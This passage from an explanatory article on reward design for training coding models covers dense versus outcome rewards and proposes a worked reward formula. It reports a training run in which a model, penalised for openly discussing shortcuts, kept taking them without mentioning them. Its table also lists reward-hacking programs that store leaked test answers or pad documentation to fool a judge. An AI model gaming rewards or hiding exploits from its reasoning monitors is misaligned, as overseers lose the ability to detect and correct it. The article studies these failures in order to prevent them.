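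The argument for dense rewards is that many tasks are never solved without them. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 8 percent of the time. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, that figure drops to 0.8 percent, and the model learns nothing from almost every group. R1-Zero began from a strong model that already solved some of the training problems, but a robot that starts with random movements may never succeed.

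So the two sides disagree more about how often the learner succeeds at the start than about rewards. Developers can raise that rate without adding hints by starting with easier problems, or they can have the model make more attempts at each problem. With 64 attempts per group instead of eight, the model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has at least one success in 47 percent of groups. Making that many attempts takes a lot of compute when each one is a long session on a large software project.

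Masud and colleagues recommend giving feedback at the finest level where it is reliable and keeping the final tests as the main reward. For example, a compiler can check some intermediate steps of a program, but similarity to a reference solution is weak evidence that the program works. Outcome rewards such as final tests can also go wrong on hard problems, where an exploit may be the only output that receives any reward.

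### Penalties on signs of misbehaviour

Penalising the sign that gives an exploit away can make the exploit harder to detect. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

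A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by using it without writing about it, and it loses no reward by doing the second. Designers who tracked only how often the model discussed the shortcut would have seen a large improvement. They should therefore keep any measure they need for finding misbehaviour out of the reward. They can still act on what they find by fixing the task or by permitting the shortcut in the training prompt.

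### A reward for the coding model

Masud and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 that used reinforcement learning for software tasks. The papers commonly combined rewards in fixed weighted sums, and few reported whether the rewards were first put on the same scale. None used a Pareto-aware method, which would avoid fixing the trade-offs between goals in advance. The survey excluded papers that rewarded task success without analysing the reward, so it describes research on reward design better than everyday practice.

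Masud and colleagues also propose a reporting standard. Its rules on combining rewards ask researchers to name the measure closest to the real task, put the others on a comparable scale, and stop them from making up for failed checks. For the coding model, that could give this reward:

R = −1 if the program fails any hidden test or the security check

R = s + μ × d otherwise

The speed score s is 1 if the program ranks among the fastest 30 percent of human solutions on large inputs, and 0 otherwise. The documentation score d comes from a rubric that also penalises false and redundant comments, and scores above 0.8 earn no extra reward. The multiplier μ stays between 0 and 1 and adjusts to keep the average d of the passing programs at 0.75 or above.

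The cap on d limits how far good documentation in some programs can make up for missing documentation in others. At the target, at most 6 percent of passing programs can lack documentation entirely, compared with 25 percent if d could reach 1. The designers should also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Otherwise, when a group's programs are all correct and equally fast, μ cancels, so changing it has no effect.

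With μ at 0.5, six programs would earn these rewards:

| Program | s | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fast, useful documentation | 1 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| Correct, fast, little documentation | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| Correct, slow, useful documentation | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Correct, slow, padding that fools the judge | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Faulty, fast, full documentation | not counted | not counted | −1 |
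| Stores leaked test answers, false documentation | 1 | 0.8 | 1.40 |

If the designers would rank the first five programs in the order shown, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 0.95. It falls short of 1 only because the reward gives the same score to useful documentation and padding. If they add the last program and rank it at the bottom, the coefficient falls to 0.36. They would learn from this drop that the tests need better protection, but they would have added that program only if they had already thought of leaked answers.

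The standard also calls for evidence that the parts of the reward measure what they should. Here the designers would report how closely the documentation score tracks programmers' success at changing the code. During training, they would compare the reward with results on new tests and with those programmers' results, to check whether the reward keeps rising after real quality stops improving. They would also repeat the training with different weights on the parts and with each part removed in turn, and judge every version by the new tests and the programmers' results instead of by the total reward.

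Several faults remain. A program can pass every hidden test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover, and the security check finds only the kinds of flaw it was written to detect. The speed score gives the same credit for faster input handling as for a better algorithm. Having programmers check the documentation score is expensive, so it will go unchecked for long stretches of training, during which the judge's mistakes can grow. The outside measures can also become less reliable with repeated use. If the designers try 20 versions of the reward and keep the one with the best results on the new tests, part of its lead will be luck, so they need a final set of tests and readers that they didn't use to choose it.
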